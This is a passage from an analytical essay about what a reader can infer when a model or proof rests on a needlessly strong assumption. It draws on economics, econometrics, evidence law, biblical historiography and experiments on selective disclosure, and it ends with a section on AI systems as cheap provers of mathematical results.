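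Allowing for risky assets would have been an obvious weaker premise. Pfleiderer says that DeAngelo and Stulz had no explicit model of that case, although they maintained that borrowing should be high there too. A reader might infer that they had tried to build one and failed. Pfleiderer does not go that far, because he is writing about how people use models and sets aside the motives of those who build them. The filter checks whether S is credible, and a model can fail it whether or not anybody tried W.

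### Filter or test?

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to the filter. They would test a model rigorously against data wherever possible rather than reject it in advance for its assumptions. Macroeconomists can do this with indirect inference, whose history Minford and Xu (2024) review in *Indirect Inference*. Researchers simulate the model many times and fit the same simple statistical description to each simulated history and to the real one. They reject the model if the description of the real history lies far outside the range of the simulated ones.

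Economists have argued about assumptions since 1953, when Milton Friedman wrote that one should judge a model by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Pfleiderer answers that for many models nobody can describe a decisive test. Some economists believe, for instance, that short-term debt disciplines bank managers. No manager threatens to stop working unless the bank pays more, they argue, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. When Pfleiderer asked people who called this an empirical question what evidence would settle it, most had no answer.

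A well-known event counts against the theory, however. In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on trades by an employee known as the London Whale, and depositors did not run. Presumably they would not have run if the chief executive had demanded a bonus of that size either, so something other than the threat of a run must prevent such demands.

Hatcher and Minford have the stronger argument when a demanding test is available. If a model has predicted well in many similar cases, readers can rely on that record even if S is false, and the author's reason for choosing S hardly matters. The vendor's buyer would learn more from years of logs under similar traffic than from the proof. Without such a record, the model supports C only to the extent that S is credible, and the filter is the best check available.

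### Assumptions that make a problem solvable

Economists often choose a strong assumption simply because they can't solve the problem without it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls this a tractability assumption and gives examples from the measurement of productivity. In 1957 Robert Solow calculated productivity growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. But these shares depend on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which statistical agencies do not normally record. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, so that shares of income could stand in for shares of cost. (He also assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output.)

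Measured this way, US productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Suppose that firms charge 20% more than marginal cost, labour receives 60% of income, and productivity is constant. Labour's share of costs is then 1.2 × 60%, or 72%. If hours worked rise by 5% in a boom and capital stays the same, output rises by 3.6%. Solow's formula attributes 0.6 × 5%, or 3%, to the extra hours and counts the remaining 0.6% as productivity growth.

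In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and found that prices above marginal cost explained at least part of the pattern. To do this, he had to make a new assumption that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random variation. Werner Roeger did without that assumption in 1995. Hindriks concludes that economists make progress by finding ways to relax their tractability assumptions.

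Solow had an innocent reason for assuming perfect competition, but the conclusion that productivity rises in booms still depended partly on that assumption. An innocent reason for choosing a strong premise gives readers less reason to doubt that a weaker premise would yield the same conclusion, but no reason to become more confident that it would.

Economists also don't always relax their assumptions later. Cherrier's *The Price of Virtue* traces how their attitude changed. In 1932 Joan Robinson wrote that a manageable set of assumptions is likely to be unreal, and hoped that better techniques would help. By 1993 Paul Krugman was calling such simplifications virtues. Cherrier calls it a "tractability trap" when economists adopt assumptions temporarily and then keep them as conventions. Hardly anybody in such a trap tries W, so t is low.

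In 1943 the Australian economist Ronald Walker gave a less charitable explanation, which was that economists avoided realistic assumptions because they would destroy established theories, not because they were too complicated to use. If Robinson was right, W may well yield C once somebody has the technique, but if Walker was right, W does not yield C.

### Swapping one false assumption for another

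Readers can sometimes decide between these explanations without knowing anybody's motives. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) separates a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism it studies, from its tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics work. In robustness analysis, economists keep the substantial assumptions and try to derive the same result with different tractability assumptions, which are often just as unrealistic but in other ways. If the result still follows, it probably does not depend on any particular false assumption; otherwise, the original tractability assumption did more than simplify the mathematics.

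The buyer could ask the vendor to replace S with "requests arrive in pairs, and pairs are at least three seconds apart". This premise is no more realistic than S, and neither implies the other. But if the system still meets its deadlines, it doesn't rely on having only one request to handle at a time.

Some assumptions are hard to replace. Many models of trade treat transport costs as though part of the cargo melted on the way, like an iceberg. Cherrier reports Chiara Lisciandra's argument that this assumption is so closely tied to the rest of one well-known model that relaxing it changes the whole structure. Kuorikoski and colleagues mention the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's complaint that economists rarely vary their tractability assumptions, although these most need checking. An author who tries several replacements can also choose which ones to report.

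### One regression out of thousands

A researcher with data can try assumptions much faster than a theorist. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, wrote that econometricians fit many statistical models, perhaps thousands, and report the one or several they find pleasing. Each fitted model rests on assumptions about which variables matter, how they are related and which observations to include. Standard formulas for the uncertainty of an estimate are invalid after such a search, because they take those assumptions as given.

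Leamer called an inference fragile if minor changes in the assumptions can reverse it. To show how fragile an inference can be, he used 1950 data on murder in 44 US states. A regression on all the available variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagree about which variables certainly belong in the equation. Each may drop or combine the variables they are unsure about, which gives a range of estimates.

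| Researcher | Variables that certainly belong | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Right winger | Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −4.1 to 17.3 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −12.4 to 25.6 |

A negative number means that executions cause murders. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data about deterrence was too fragile to believe.

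Some of these positions differ only in strength. The rational maximizer is certain of every variable that the right winger is certain of, and of the economic ones too. This stronger assumption gives a narrower range within the right winger's. If a paper reported only the rational maximizer's range, readers might wonder whether executions would still appear to deter murder under the right winger's assumptions. They would, but only barely, and they might not under the eye-for-an-eye assumptions.

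### Stronger assumptions and sharper answers

An inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger, which the econometrician Charles Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Suppose 80% of the people who took a training course answer a survey, and 60% of those who answer have jobs. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, the employment rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. If between 40% and 70% of them have jobs, the rate is between 56% and 62%. If they have jobs at the same rate as the people who answered, it is exactly 60%.

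A researcher who wants a single number must make a strong assumption, because weaker assumptions provably do not give one. Readers therefore have no reason to suspect that the researcher tried a weaker assumption and failed, just as they have none when a mathematician has proved that an axiom is necessary. But a researcher may want to show only that more than half of the trainees have jobs. For this it is enough that more than 10% of those who did not answer have jobs, so assuming that they are just like those who answered is needlessly strong.

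### What an unusual specification says about the usual one

Most fields have a usual way to analyse a given kind of data, so readers notice departures from it. A two-tailed test can detect an effect in either direction, and an estimate passes at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A one-tailed test can detect an effect in only one direction and requires 1.645 standard errors. Researchers who use it in effect assume that an effect in the other direction is impossible or irrelevant. Readers may suspect that the estimate failed the two-tailed test, but they can often check by doubling the reported p-value. A one-tailed p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which fails, while 0.01 becomes 0.02, which passes.

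In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had 1.19 times the usual risk of lung cancer, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35. The agency argued that a one-tailed test was appropriate because only an increase in risk was plausible. Most researchers use 95% intervals, and critics suspected that a 95% interval would have included 1, meaning no effect. But anyone can calculate the 95% interval from the 90% one. It runs from about 1.01 to 1.38, so the estimate would have been statistically significant by the usual standard too.

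Readers can't undo an odd exclusion so easily. If a study of wages leaves out the 1950s, only someone with the data can check the full sample. The update formula applies here if "W yields C" means that the usual specification gives a significant result. The chance of finding this result, f, is practically 1, because running the regression gives the answer at once. If t and p are both 0.95, q is about 0.90. Seeing the odd specification then lowers the probability that the usual one works from 0.60 to 0.13, compared with 0.35 in the vendor's case. The fall should be smaller if the author had a good reason for the exclusion, such as a change in how the government defined wages.

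Even if the usual specification failed, the reader may have learned little about wages. If the p-value is 0.06 with the 1950s and 0.04 without them, the evidence is almost equally strong either way. Excluding the decade matters more if the author tried many exclusions. When there is no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Specifications that share most of their data are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

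In 2016 Abel Brodeur and three colleagues estimated how common such choices are, using about 50,000 tests published in three leading economics journals between 2005 and 2011. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05, a pattern that journals' preference for significant results could not fully explain. They concluded that researchers had chosen specifications that made their results significant, and that this accounted for 10% to 20% of the barely significant results. A barely significant result is therefore weak grounds for suspicion by itself, and a reader needs something more specific, such as an unexplained exclusion.

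### Reporting the weakest assumptions directly

Researchers can spare readers this guesswork by finding how far they can weaken their assumptions before the conclusion fails. In the survey, the claim that more than half the trainees have jobs fails if only 10% of those who did not answer have one. With two assumptions to weaken, the points where the conclusion starts to fail form a line, which Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier call a breakdown frontier.

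Suppose the researcher wants to show that the course helped people find jobs, and also surveys a group who did not take it. Again 80% answer, and 50% of those have jobs, so the difference between the groups is 10 percentage points. There are two worries. The trainees might have done better anyway, by up to b points. And in each group, the employment rate among people who did not answer might differ from the rate among those who did, by up to m points. Since a fifth of each group did not answer, the second worry could reduce the trainees' rate by 0.2m and raise the other group's by 0.2m. In the worst case, the effect of the course is

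10 − b − 0.4m.

The conclusion holds as long as this is positive. If everyone who did not answer is like those who did (m = 0), b can be anything below 10. If m is 10, b must be below 6, and if m is 25, the groups can't differ at all. A reader who thinks that b is at most 4 and m at most 10 can accept the conclusion, because at least 2 points of the effect remain, but a reader who would allow b to be 8 and m to be 10 can't.

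Each point on the frontier marks a different pair of assumptions that is barely too weak, and no pair entails another. The researcher does not have to guess which pair readers will find easiest to believe. The frontier covers only assumptions that readers can judge separately from the conclusion. In their 2020 analysis of experiments and similar studies, Masten and Poirier weaken the assumption of random assignment together with the assumption that treatment would leave people's ranking by outcome unchanged, and they allow for sampling error.

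Many choices, such as which control variables to include, are not a matter of degree. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson introduced the specification curve for handling such choices. Researchers list every specification they consider reasonable, run them all, and plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks below showing the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether the published specification is typical, although they still depend on the researcher to list the reasonable ones fairly. Simonsohn and colleagues used the method to run 1,728 specifications for a study claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people.

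### Persuaders who choose the model

Some economists have built theories in which the persuader's only decision is which model or variables to present. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) consider a persuader who can't change the data but can propose a way to interpret them. The audience prefers whichever model better explains the data, given the audience's prior beliefs.

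This limits what the persuader can achieve. Suppose an investor gives a probability of 0.3 that a fund manager is skilled, and the manager proposes a model of the fund's past returns. By Bayes' theorem, the investor's new probability is

0.3 × P(returns if the manager is skilled) / P(returns),

where the proposed model supplies both probabilities. The denominator measures how well the model fits. Since the other probability can't exceed 1, the result can't exceed 0.3 divided by the fit. A model with a fit of 0.5 can raise the investor's probability to 0.6 at most. A model on which these returns were bound to happen fits perfectly, but leaves the probability at 0.3.

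The investor in this theory draws no inference from the manager's choice of model. If the manager proposes that only returns since a recent change of strategy are informative, the investor asks how well this explains the record, but not why the manager needed to set aside the earlier years.

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a persuader who chooses which variables to reveal and how to explain them. Naïve receivers accept any causal model consistent with the data on those variables. Sophisticated receivers accept a causal claim only if the data rule out every rival explanation that uses the same variables.

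In the main example, people with MBA degrees earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree itself raises pay, so it also presents data on job experience. Degrees and experience are unrelated in the population as a whole but related among people with the same earnings. If there are no other variables, the only explanation that fits is that the degree and experience both raise earnings. This convinces even a sophisticated employee, although the claim is false. To refute it, an employer would have to reveal data on both ability and social skills. In general, the employer would have to reveal every common cause.

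Neither kind of receiver considers variables that the persuader has left out. Burkovskaya and Starkov defend this assumption on the grounds that an unseen common cause could explain any data, which would leave receivers with no clear way to choose between explanations. This is less of a problem when the receiver can name the missing variable, as most people considering an MBA could. The school's argument depends on the strong premise that no variable besides experience matters. An employee could suspect that the school has no evidence from equally able and sociable people, because it would have presented that evidence, and in this example the employee would be right.

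Real audiences may be closer to those in the models. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite an experiment by Chiara Aina and Florian Schneider in which most participants put all their confidence in the best-fitting model instead of dividing it among several.

Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model a research community that carries out a study only if the assumption the study needs is plausible enough, and then updates its beliefs as though that assumption were true. The community's beliefs can therefore remain wrong however many studies it does. The basic model has only one available assumption, so the choice of assumption reveals nothing. They suggest future work on the choice between a strong assumption that answers an ambitious question and a weak one that answers a modest question.

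## How do courts, historians and ordinary listeners draw the inference?

Courts tell jurors to consider what other evidence a party could have shown them, and historians apply a similar rule to the boasts of kings. Psychologists and economists have measured how far ordinary people reason this way without being told to. The evidence in these cases is usually a witness, a boast or a sample rather than a proof, which affects what an audience may conclude.

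### Weaker evidence from a party who had better

California's legislature wrote the inference into law in 1965. Under the California Evidence Code's *Section 412* (2024), a court should view evidence "with distrust" if the party offering it could have produced something stronger and more satisfactory. Judges can pass this on to jurors through a model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 203. Party Having Power to Produce Better Evidence* (2023). Its notes cite a 1982 case in which the instruction was proper because participants had testified from memory about the date of a meeting several years earlier, when the company's records might have been stronger evidence.

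According to the notes, a judge should also not give the instruction unless there is some evidence that the party could have produced better evidence, and that better evidence must be admissible. If the judge has excluded a party's best document, jurors can infer nothing from its absence. The inference was once a mandatory presumption in California, but jurors may now decide whether to draw it. This fits the update formula, where the weight of a missing proof depends on q, the chance that the vendor would have presented a proof if W yields C.

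The requirement of power does not carry over directly to the vendor. A company's records contain some date whether or not it helps the company, but a proof of C from W can exist only if W yields C. Evidence that the vendor had the power to produce such a proof would therefore settle the buyer's question in the vendor's favour. The buyer instead needs evidence that the vendor could have found out whether W yields C. The closest equivalent to company records would be the output of a tool like the one Giannakopoulou and colleagues built, which computes the weakest assumption that is enough. If the buyer knows that the vendor ran such a tool, an answer exists whether or not W is enough, so t and f are both 1. With p at 0.9, q is about the same as for the wage study that left out the 1950s, and S is equally strong evidence that W is not enough.

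Section 412 also directs the distrust at the evidence a party did offer. That makes sense for memories of a meeting, which are less likely to be right if the records contradict them. But if the buyer's engineers have checked a proof of C from S, the proof still guarantees that C is at least as probable as S. The buyer should distrust only confidence in C beyond that guarantee.

### The absent witness

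The idea is older than California's statute. In *Blatch v Archer* (1774), the English judge Lord Mansfield called it a maxim that courts should weigh evidence according to the proof that one side had the power to produce and the other had the power to contradict. An English court had already applied the first half of this maxim in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as if it had been of the finest quality. This assumption is as sceptical as that of Grossman's buyers, who take a box without a label to be empty. It was reasonable here because the goldsmith's shop had certainly had the stones.

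The missing-witness rule applies the same reasoning to people. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the US Supreme Court said that if only one party can realistically produce a witness who would clarify the facts, but does not, courts presume the testimony would have been unfavourable to that party. The defendant's wife was absent in that case, but the law at the time did not let her testify, so the Court held that the prosecutor should not have commented on her absence.

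The main criticism of the rule is that it leaves jurors to guess why a lawyer did not call a witness. The witness might be forgetful or unpleasant, or might only repeat what others have said. Innocent explanations like these lower p, and jurors are poorly placed to judge them. The rule also gives lawyers a reason to call unnecessary witnesses. In *Herbert v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1990), a federal appeals court concluded that the rule no longer had a place in federal civil trials, partly because modern procedure lets each side find and question the other's witnesses before trial.

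If both sides could have called the witness, the silence of each is evidence, and the two silences point in opposite directions. This is the second half of Lord Mansfield's maxim, and it matters for proofs as well. Suppose a competitor has access to the vendor's system and would love to publish a burst of requests that makes it late. Let r be the chance that the competitor would find and publish one if W does not yield C. When the buyer sees a proof from S and hears nothing from the competitor, the odds that W yields C change by a factor of

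(1 − q) / (1 − r).

With q at 0.648 and r at 0.3, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.43, compared with 0.35 without a competitor. If r equals q, it does not fall. A buyer therefore has more reason to suspect a strong premise when nobody else has had both the means and the motive to look for a counterexample.

### The least the king could have done

The biblical historian Baruch Halpern argues that the many conquests in the annals of the Assyrian kings were real campaigns that scribes described as grandly as they could, so that burning a grain field became the conquest of the territory beyond it. Halpern's rule for reading such texts, the Tiglath-Pileser principle, is to ask "what is the minimum the king might have done" to make the claim. A king who announces that he conquered Egypt may have only raided a border station in the Sinai. But he must have done something, because his first audience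 knew enough to reject a complete invention.

Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, formalize this as a relation between possible states of the world. They write s → s′ if a speaker could declare s′ when s is the truth. A listener who hears s′ can conclude that the truth is one of the states with an arrow leading to s′, which together form the preimage of s′. For "I conquered Egypt", the preimage includes a border raid, a real invasion and everything in between, but not a year spent at home.

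The approach builds on a model by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in which speakers can lie but have limited imagination. The listener publishes rules that an acceptable story must satisfy, and a speaker whose true story breaks a rule changes only what that rule requires. Suppose an employer's only rule is that applicants with a degree and no experience must have a reference. An applicant with a degree but neither experience nor a reference may falsely claim a reference, but does not think of claiming experience instead. An employer who hears "degree, no experience, reference" therefore knows that the first two parts are true and only the third is in doubt. Conradie and colleagues also allow relations that do not come from such rules, including ones that depend on what the audience already knows.

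A vendor who presents a proof of C from S may also be able to prove C from W, or may be able to prove it only from S. The formal relation from what a vendor can prove to what it presents does not, alone, distinguish between these cases. Under Halpern's rule, we assume the lesser achievement and conclude that the vendor can prove C only from S. The justification is that kings claim as much as they can get away with, which corresponds to p close to 1. With the vendor, however, there is no exaggeration to correct for, because the buyer has checked the proof.

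In the earlier count, 432 of the 6,112 vendors who presented S were holding back a proof from W, so a buyer who assumes the least about what a vendor has achieved, and therefore assumes no proof from W, will be right about 93% of the time. But W yields C for 35% of the 6,112 vendors. The Tiglath-Pileser principle is therefore a much better guide to what a vendor has proved than to what the system can do.

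A reader also needs to know what a text's author wanted. Halpern dates most of the biblical story of King David to Solomon's reign, and thinks it was meant to glorify David and strengthen Solomon's position. Halpern concludes that David was probably innocent of only one murder in the Books of Samuel, the one they accuse him of. The victim was Uriah, whose wife Bathsheba was Solomon's mother. According to Halpern, people had known Solomon as Uriah's son, so a story in which David took Uriah's wife gave Solomon a royal father. A reader who thought the text existed only to flatter David would not understand why it accused him. A buyer can make a similar mistake by assuming that the vendor cares only about deadlines, when the vendor chose S so that one proof would also cover overheating.

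### Faint praise

Psychologists have since tested references like the one the teacher writes in Grice's example, which praise a pupil only for things that hardly matter. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, attribute the damage done by faint praise to what readers infer when critical evidence is missing. They had tested the idea in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009) with 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read part of James Driver's application to study mathematics and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read that James was punctual and always did his best to look smart, and rated him again.

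The students' ratings fell when the remark about punctuality came from the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his last two years at school. There was no reliable change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had first described James as sharp and clever, the remark raised the ratings slightly. So the students marked James down for the remark only when the speaker must have known how good he was at mathematics and had not said.

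In the formal account, someone describing James can say that he is good at mathematics, say that he is not, or say nothing about it. Silence is evidence that he is bad at mathematics if it is more likely when he is bad than when he is good. Harris and colleagues asked the students to estimate these probabilities, and nearly all of those who read only the weak remark gave estimates that met this condition. The four who did not showed no faint praise effect. The model's predictions from each student's estimates correlated with that student's ratings at 0.43, although the model had no adjustable parameters.

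This is the vendor's formula applied to a teacher, with the teacher's expertise corresponding to t and f. The evidence that expertise matters is weaker than it first appears, because the difference between the two sources was significant only on a one-tailed test. The two-tailed p-value is about 0.07, though the researchers had predicted the direction.

### The Stick Contest

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested the inference with a game that removes most of the background knowledge people bring to school references. Five sticks, hidden from the judge, are each one to nine inches long. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one. The judge knows all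 of this.

The researchers recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. Each participant first considered which stick each contestant would show, given sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They then acted as the judge in a new game, in which they saw one stick and marked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether the average was above or below five inches. Some saw strong evidence, such as a nine-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", and others saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the same contestant.

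Of the participants, 485 (67%) had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. For this group, weak evidence backfired: their average judgment after seeing it was 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. The average among the 238 who had not expected the strongest evidence was 50.1. Taken literally, a six-inch stick is evidence for "longer", but it counted against the contestant among people who thought a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it.

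The first group was right to lower its estimate, and could have lowered it much further. Suppose each stick is equally likely to have any whole-inch length from one to nine, independently of the others. If someone draws a six-inch stick at random, the chance that the average exceeds five inches is about 54%. If the six-inch stick is the longest of the five, the chance is under 3%, because the other four would all have to be nearly as long. A judgment of 34.7 would suit someone who thought the contestant had slightly less than an even chance of showing the longest stick and otherwise chose at random. Everyone in this group had said that contestants would show their strongest evidence, so either they were unsure of that or they did not fully apply it to their estimates.

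Barnett and colleagues also compared mathematical models of the judgments. In their own model, the judge imagines how a contestant would choose among the available sticks, and a parameter sets how strongly the contestant favours persuasive ones. In the main alternatives, the judge compares the evidence with a fixed standard, so a six-inch stick might count against the contestant just because it falls short. Their model fitted best when it treated the two groups of participants differently, but its advantage was small relative to the uncertainty. The difference between the groups is the more convincing result, since a fixed standard doesn't explain why judgments would depend on what people expect contestants to do.

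The experiment did not control those expectations, so people who expected weaker evidence may also have differed in attention or motivation. Everyone also thought about the contestants' choices before judging, which may have prompted some people to draw an inference they would not have drawn by themselves. A buyer reading a proof gets no such prompt. The buyer also has to think of alternatives such as "at most ten requests a second" without help, whereas the judges knew that a stick could be nine inches long.

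### When weak evidence hurts for another reason

Before the Stick Contest, psychologists had found that weak evidence can backfire, and some explained it differently. In 2011 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about the bill, even though others judged the tax credit by itself to be positive evidence.

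Brown University (2011) describes two further experiments with money at stake. Participants could take $10 for certain or receive $30 if a prediction came true. Anyone who thought the prediction more than one-third likely could expect a higher average payout from betting on it. One prediction was that the Republicans would retake the House of Representatives in 2010. Fewer people bet on it after learning a piece of weak evidence for it, that a Republican candidate in a close race had received an endorsement. Another prediction was that milk in a refrigerator would spoil by a certain date, and the weak evidence was a 30-minute power cut.

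Fernbach and his colleagues argue that people concentrate on the cause someone has mentioned and neglect the others. People told about a $250 credit for electric cars ask whether $250 would sell many cars, and forget about petrol prices and better batteries. The paper's abstract, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, says that the second experiment ruled out the explanation that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence. One reader of the post objected that people usually give their best evidence for a claim, so weak evidence suggests they have nothing stronger. Another objected that a credit of only $250 is itself a sign that Congress had little interest in promoting electric cars.

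The two explanations are compatible, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, and each may be right about different cases. A power cut has no motive, so nobody can wonder why it didn't provide stronger evidence that the milk would spoil, though they can still wonder why the person who mentioned it didn't. But neglect of other causes does not explain why judgments in the Stick Contest depended on what people expected of contestants.

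The distinction matters for the buyer because neglect would be a mistake. A proof from S draws attention to one way the system can meet its deadlines, with requests staying a second apart. If the buyer gives that a probability of 0.3 and forgets that the system may also meet its deadlines when requests come closer together, P(C) becomes 0.3. In the earlier calculation, the proof from S instead raised P(C) from 0.555 to 0.644, even after the buyer allowed for the missing proof from W. So a buyer whose confidence drops sharply on seeing a strong premise may not have inferred anything about failed attempts, and may have mistaken the minimum probability that the proof guarantees for an estimate.

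### Too many reasons

Listeners can also draw an inference when a speaker argues more than seems necessary. Pulapura, Rohde and Lai (2026), in *The lady doth protest too much!*, showed 60 people text-message conversations in which someone mentioned doing something ordinary or unusual and gave either four reasons for it or none. When the action was ordinary, the reasons led participants to think that the speaker had expected disapproval. The reasons did not have this effect when the action was unusual and the other person had asked for an explanation.

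The reasons made the unusual actions look better but had no measurable effect on how the ordinary ones looked. In Pulapura and colleagues' model, superfluous reasons could make an action look worse than no reasons, but this did not happen in the experiment. The inference about the speaker seems to have cancelled the benefit of the reasons without reversing it.

Giving superfluous reasons is only loosely similar to using a needlessly strong premise, because an extra reason further supports the conclusion, while an extra assumption gives the verifier one more thing to doubt. The experiment is also about what the speaker believes about the audience, not what the speaker tried and failed to do. It would apply more directly to a vendor who sent four separate proofs of C when the buyer had asked for one, and the buyer might then wonder what doubts the vendor expected.

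### Do listeners discount enough?

Disclosure theory predicts that audiences will treat missing evidence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. If vendors know buyers are this trusting, those with a costly proof from W will present it less often, which lowers p.

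A buyer looking at a proof from S, however, has been shown something and has to ask what the vendor selected it from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied that situation with 414 students in New York in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The sender sees the colour and draws some balls, then shows a limited number of them to the receiver, who states the probability that the urn is red. Senders earn more when the stated probability is higher, and receivers earn more on average when it is more accurate.

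Suppose the sender may show only one ball, and shows an A. If the sender drew just that ball, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If the sender drew 50 balls and picked the best, the probability is only about 0.50, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in more than 99% of such draws. Receivers' average answer was 0.82 in the first case, which was correct, and 0.64 in the second, which was too high.

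Some senders didn't show their best ball, so an A from a sender with 50 balls was slightly more informative than this calculation implies. Farina and colleagues therefore calculated the best response to the senders' actual choices. The table compares this response with how far the receivers lowered their answers, in percentage points, for messages of equal quality. The baseline in each row is the game in which the sender could show every ball drawn.

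| Balls shown (at most) | Balls drawn | Receivers' reduction | Best reduction | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

Receivers clearly understood that the senders were selecting which balls to show, and made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in three of the four cases. These figures come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, after the receivers had repeatedly learned the urn's colour and seen which balls the sender could have shown. Buyers rarely get such feedback, since they may never find out whether W was enough. A buyer who made two-thirds of the necessary correction would lower the probability that W yields C from 0.60 to about 0.43 instead of 0.35, and would end with P(C) at 0.67 instead of 0.644.

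Some senders passed up the chance to mislead, and earned less as a result. When senders could show up to three balls out of 50, 17% of them fell into a group that showed their best balls if the urn was red but often showed poor ones if it was yellow. Vendors might similarly decline to offer a proof from S when they know of a burst that brings the system down. If 17% of the vendors who knew held back in this way, and 72% of vendors would know when W does not yield C, seeing S would lower the probability that W yields C to 0.38. The correction is small, and companies with a contract at stake may be less scrupulous than students playing for about $30.

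Other experiments have produced mixed results on how well receivers adjust. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders with several attributes to disclose expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious of the rest, but it did not. If vendors similarly overestimate buyers' suspicion, they will try harder to present a proof from W, and S will be worse news than buyers realise. In *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) varied how much buyers knew about the pool of available information. The buyers adapted quite effectively and, if anything, became more sceptical. Koch and colleagues suggest that naivety may be less common when realistic features of a situation prompt people to look closely.

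*When Public Signals Backfire* describes an experiment in which everyone saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was favourable, receivers thought better of senders who stayed silent, and senders disclosed less. The signal could leave receivers knowing less than they would have without it. Similarly, a vendor with a favourable industry certificate may feel little pressure to replace S with W.

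None of these experiments used a proof or varied the strength of its premise. A direct test could give all participants the same valid proof of C from S, but tell half that the prover chose S and the other half that the experimenter assigned it. With the buyer's figures, the probability that W yields C should fall from 0.60 to 0.35 in the first group and stay at 0.60 in the second. If confidence in C dropped equally in both groups, the cause would be something other than an inference about the prover's choice, perhaps the neglect that Fernbach and his colleagues describe. The experimenter would have to ask about C and W separately, since a person could lose confidence in one but not the other. Varying the prover's skill, as Harris and colleagues varied the referee's, would show whether people also allow for the chance that an unskilled prover missed a proof that exists.

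## What changes when the prover is an AI system?

If the vendor's proof came from an AI system, the buyer can use the same update formula, but t, f and p now depend on the system's training and instructions. Values that suit an experienced engineer can be much too high or too low for an AI system.

### Attempts are cheap

An engineer might not try W because a proof could take a month, but an AI system's attempt costs very little. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open research problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computation needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. A vendor with access to such a model has no good reason not to try "at most ten requests per second", and can try it many times. Both t and f can then come close to 1, which makes S much stronger evidence that W does not yield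 C.

But a low price raises t only if somebody asks for the proof. One of the ten results was that nonsofic groups, infinite groups that finite permutations can't approximate, exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi points out that two models already available to the public, Sol and Fable, have since proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. So the lack of an earlier proof from them was poor evidence that they couldn't find one.

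Repeated attempts also help less than they seem to. Suppose that in half the cases where W yields C, the proof needs an idea that this model never produces. Then f can't exceed 0.5, however many runs the vendor pays for. Even with t and p at 1, seeing S lowers the probability that W yields C only from 0.60 to 0.43.

### One failed run

The best record of machine attempts so far is OpenAI's release of October 2026, which also contained the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Zvi quotes a line from the prompt instructing the model to resolve the problem fully even if it was "open".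 The average solution took about three hours of computation.

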